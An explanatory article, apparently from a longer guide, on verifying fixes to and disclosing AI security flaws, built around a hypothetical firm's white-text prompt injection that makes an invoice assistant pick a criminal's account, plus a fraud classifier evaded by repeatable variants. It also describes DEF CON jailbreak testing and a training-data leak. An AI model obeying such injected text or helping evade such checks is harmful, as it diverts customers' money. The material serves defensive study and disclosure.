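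Attempts against the classifier are even less independent, because a model of this type normally gives identical payments the same score. A 1% success rate means that about one in 100 payment variants gets through. A fraudster gains nothing by resending a payment that failed, but once he finds a variant that passes, he can keep using it, and his success rate rises from 1% to nearly 100%.

An adaptive attacker, like those who beat so many published defences, uses each failure to improve the next attempt, so the 99.3% figure may understate the attacker's chances. Repeating the same test won't show whether it does, so someone who knows how the fix works has to try to beat it.

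### A procedure for closing a report

Larkfield can use the same seven steps for both reports:

1. Reproduce the attack on the unrepaired system and record the rate, including the failed attempts. At DEF CON, the software logged every prompt and answer, so participants couldn't submit only the failures that suited them.
2. Agree on a threshold before anyone starts the repair. The security team and the owner of the defence set it, using what a success would cost and how often an attacker could try. A bounty's entry requirement, such as the 50% success rate that OpenAI sets for injections, is too lenient for this.
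3. Have someone other than the fixer write the variants, and tell that person how the repair works. Test the complete system that customers use. At DEF CON, the panel discovered that OLMo's safety filter was set up to ask the model again with an instruction to refuse, when it could have inserted a refusal itself. This made jailbreaks easier.
4. Check ordinary performance on genuine cases. An assistant that rejects every invoice would pass any test of attacks.
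5. Add the successful attacks to the release tests. Cattell and colleagues want reporting systems to do this automatically with the examples that support each accepted report. The ML team should keep some variants out of its training data, or the model may learn those examples without learning to resist new ones.
6. Repeat the tests after every model update, since a later model can bring a flaw back. If the supplier doesn't announce its updates, test every night. For an attack that now works 1% of the time, Larkfield could send it 100 times a night and raise an alarm at five successes. That would cause a false alarm about once in 290 nights, and would catch a jump to 10% on the first night 98% of the time.
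7. Record who accepts the remaining risk and until when. If nobody with the authority will sign, the report stays open.

The results might look like this:

| Step | White-text invoice | Old-account payments |
|---|---|---|
| **Rate before the repair** | 62 of 100 attempts sent a payment request | 41 of 60 test frauds passed |
| **Threshold** | No money goes to an unapproved account without the customer's approval | At most 6 of 60 new test frauds pass, with no repeatable way through |
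| **Variants** | 300 from an outside tester, sent ten times each | 60 from a payment reviewer |
| **Result** | No unapproved payments, though the model chose the criminal's account 1,740 times | 4 passed, but close copies of one of them passed 8 times out of 10 |
| **Ordinary performance** | About 3 in 60 genuine invoices wait for approval | About 1,000 extra reviews a month, as expected |
| **Remaining risk** | The product manager accepts that a customer may approve a criminal's account | Nobody has accepted it yet |
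| **Decision** | Close | Keep open |

The language model is almost as easy to fool as before, choosing the criminal's account in 58% of the new trials. A team that looked only at the model would conclude that the flaw had not been fixed. Larkfield can close the report because a rule in ordinary code now stops the payment. The release tests should record both figures, so that anyone who later proposes to remove the rule can see how much depends on it.

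The limit of six test frauds comes from Larkfield's rule that no repeatable method may get more than one fraud in five through. If the true rate were one in five, six or fewer of the 60 would pass only about 3% of the time. Four passed, which was within the limit, but the reviewer made copies of those four and found that one was a new method. The ML team therefore has to keep working on the fix, and the security team can extend its temporary hold to cover that type of payment.

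### Tell the people who can act on it

Larkfield also has to decide whom to tell. Companies usually issue a security advisory, a notice that lists the vulnerable versions of a product, what an attacker could do and what users should do. Advisories work best when users can install a new version. The invoice assistant is an online service, and Cattell and colleagues point out that users of such services usually can't see which version they are using or reproduce a problem after it is fixed. Larkfield's customers have nothing to install, but they may already have lost money. Whether or not the flaw gets a CVE, an advisory should give the dates when the assistant was vulnerable and ask customers to check any payment to a new account in that period.

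Researchers normally give a company time to repair a flaw before publishing it. When a group found that ChatGPT leaked training data if told to repeat a word forever, it reported the flaw to OpenAI and waited 90 days. Bieringer and colleagues object that a flaw in a model may still have no fix by the deadline. They propose "disclosure datasets", in which organisations collect harmful inputs and share them in a batch. The participants would share the work of preparing data for the next time they strengthen their models. Suppliers would also have time before publication to restrict access or add conventional protections.

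The proposal suits attacks that come in hundreds of variants, because a supplier can test its model on all of them at once. But a model trained on the batch could do well on those examples and still fail on new ones, and urgent cases can't wait for the next batch. Real attacks may also contain customers' invoices, which raises a privacy problem. When the model or data is confidential, Bieringer and colleagues suggest demonstrating the cause on a second model with unrelated data. Larkfield could reproduce the white-text attack on a public model with an invented invoice, but this helps only if it has identified the cause correctly.

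People who find a flaw often don't know where to report it, a problem that Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) address in *FLARE-AI*. They compared 12 reporting systems, whose forms had from 7 to 53 fields. Most had no standard way to record details that developers need, such as the model's version and how the user accessed it.

Their own form begins with three questions. Has the flaw already caused harm? Could someone with bad intent use it? Does it involve child sexual abuse material? If the answer to the last question is yes, the form stops the submission and directs the person to the proper authorities. The other two answers determine which questions follow. Larkfield's researcher would answer that her test caused no harm but that a criminal could use the attack, so hers would be a vulnerability report. She must fill in six fields, including the affected system, the type of flaw and a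 description. The form has up to 30 fields, and the optional ones cover steps to reproduce the flaw, statistics, a session identifier for finding the logs and any plans to publish.

FLARE-AI then turns the answers into a file that other organisations' software can read. It suggests sending the file to the developers of the model she named, to coordinators such as CERT/CC for vulnerabilities, and to incident databases if harm has occurred. She sends the same report to each one she chooses. She can also download the file and send it herself, in which case FLARE-AI keeps no copy.

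Two features could cause trouble for Larkfield. Because the statistics are optional, a recipient may get a single prompt with no success rate and have the same argument as the DEF CON panel. Longpre and colleagues accepted this as a compromise between reporters, who wanted a short form, and recipients, who wanted more detail. The suggested recipients also depend on which model the reporter names, so a report about the invoice assistant might reach the language model's supplier but not Larkfield. Longpre and colleagues plan to improve support for flaws that spread through a supply chain.

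There is little evidence so far that FLARE-AI helps. Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, and some security researchers used prototypes to report real flaws they had found earlier. The developers then corrected the confusing terms and added the missing "unknown" options that these sessions revealed. Nobody has yet measured whether the system leads to more reports, faster triage or better coordination.

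| | Security advisory | Disclosure dataset | FLARE-AI report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contents** | Affected product, possible harm and advice | Many harmful inputs | One flaw, with the system, effects and any evidence |
| **Who receives it** | Users, and usually the public | Organisations that build or protect models | Developers, coordinators and databases that the reporter selects |
| **Use when no full fix exists** | Users can check for losses or turn off a feature | Developers can test their own models on the same attacks | Several companies can start work on mitigations at once |

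McGregor and colleagues warn that disclosure also gives attackers a guide to flaws that nobody has adequately repaired. A company that waits for a complete fix to prompt injection may never publish anything. Larkfield should instead publish its advisory once its mitigation, the new rule, is working. It can then tell customers what happened and how to check their payments, and tell other builders to keep the model from choosing where money goes. It can give the exact wording of the attack only to the supplier. Withholding the wording won't stop a skilled attacker, who can write his own, but it avoids giving everyone else an invoice they could copy.

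The old-account report needs more secrecy. Knowing which frauds the classifier misses wouldn't help customers protect themselves, but fraudsters could use that information today. Larkfield should thank the investigator, tell him that the work continues, and privately warn other payment companies, since their classifiers may also have learned to treat old accounts as safe.
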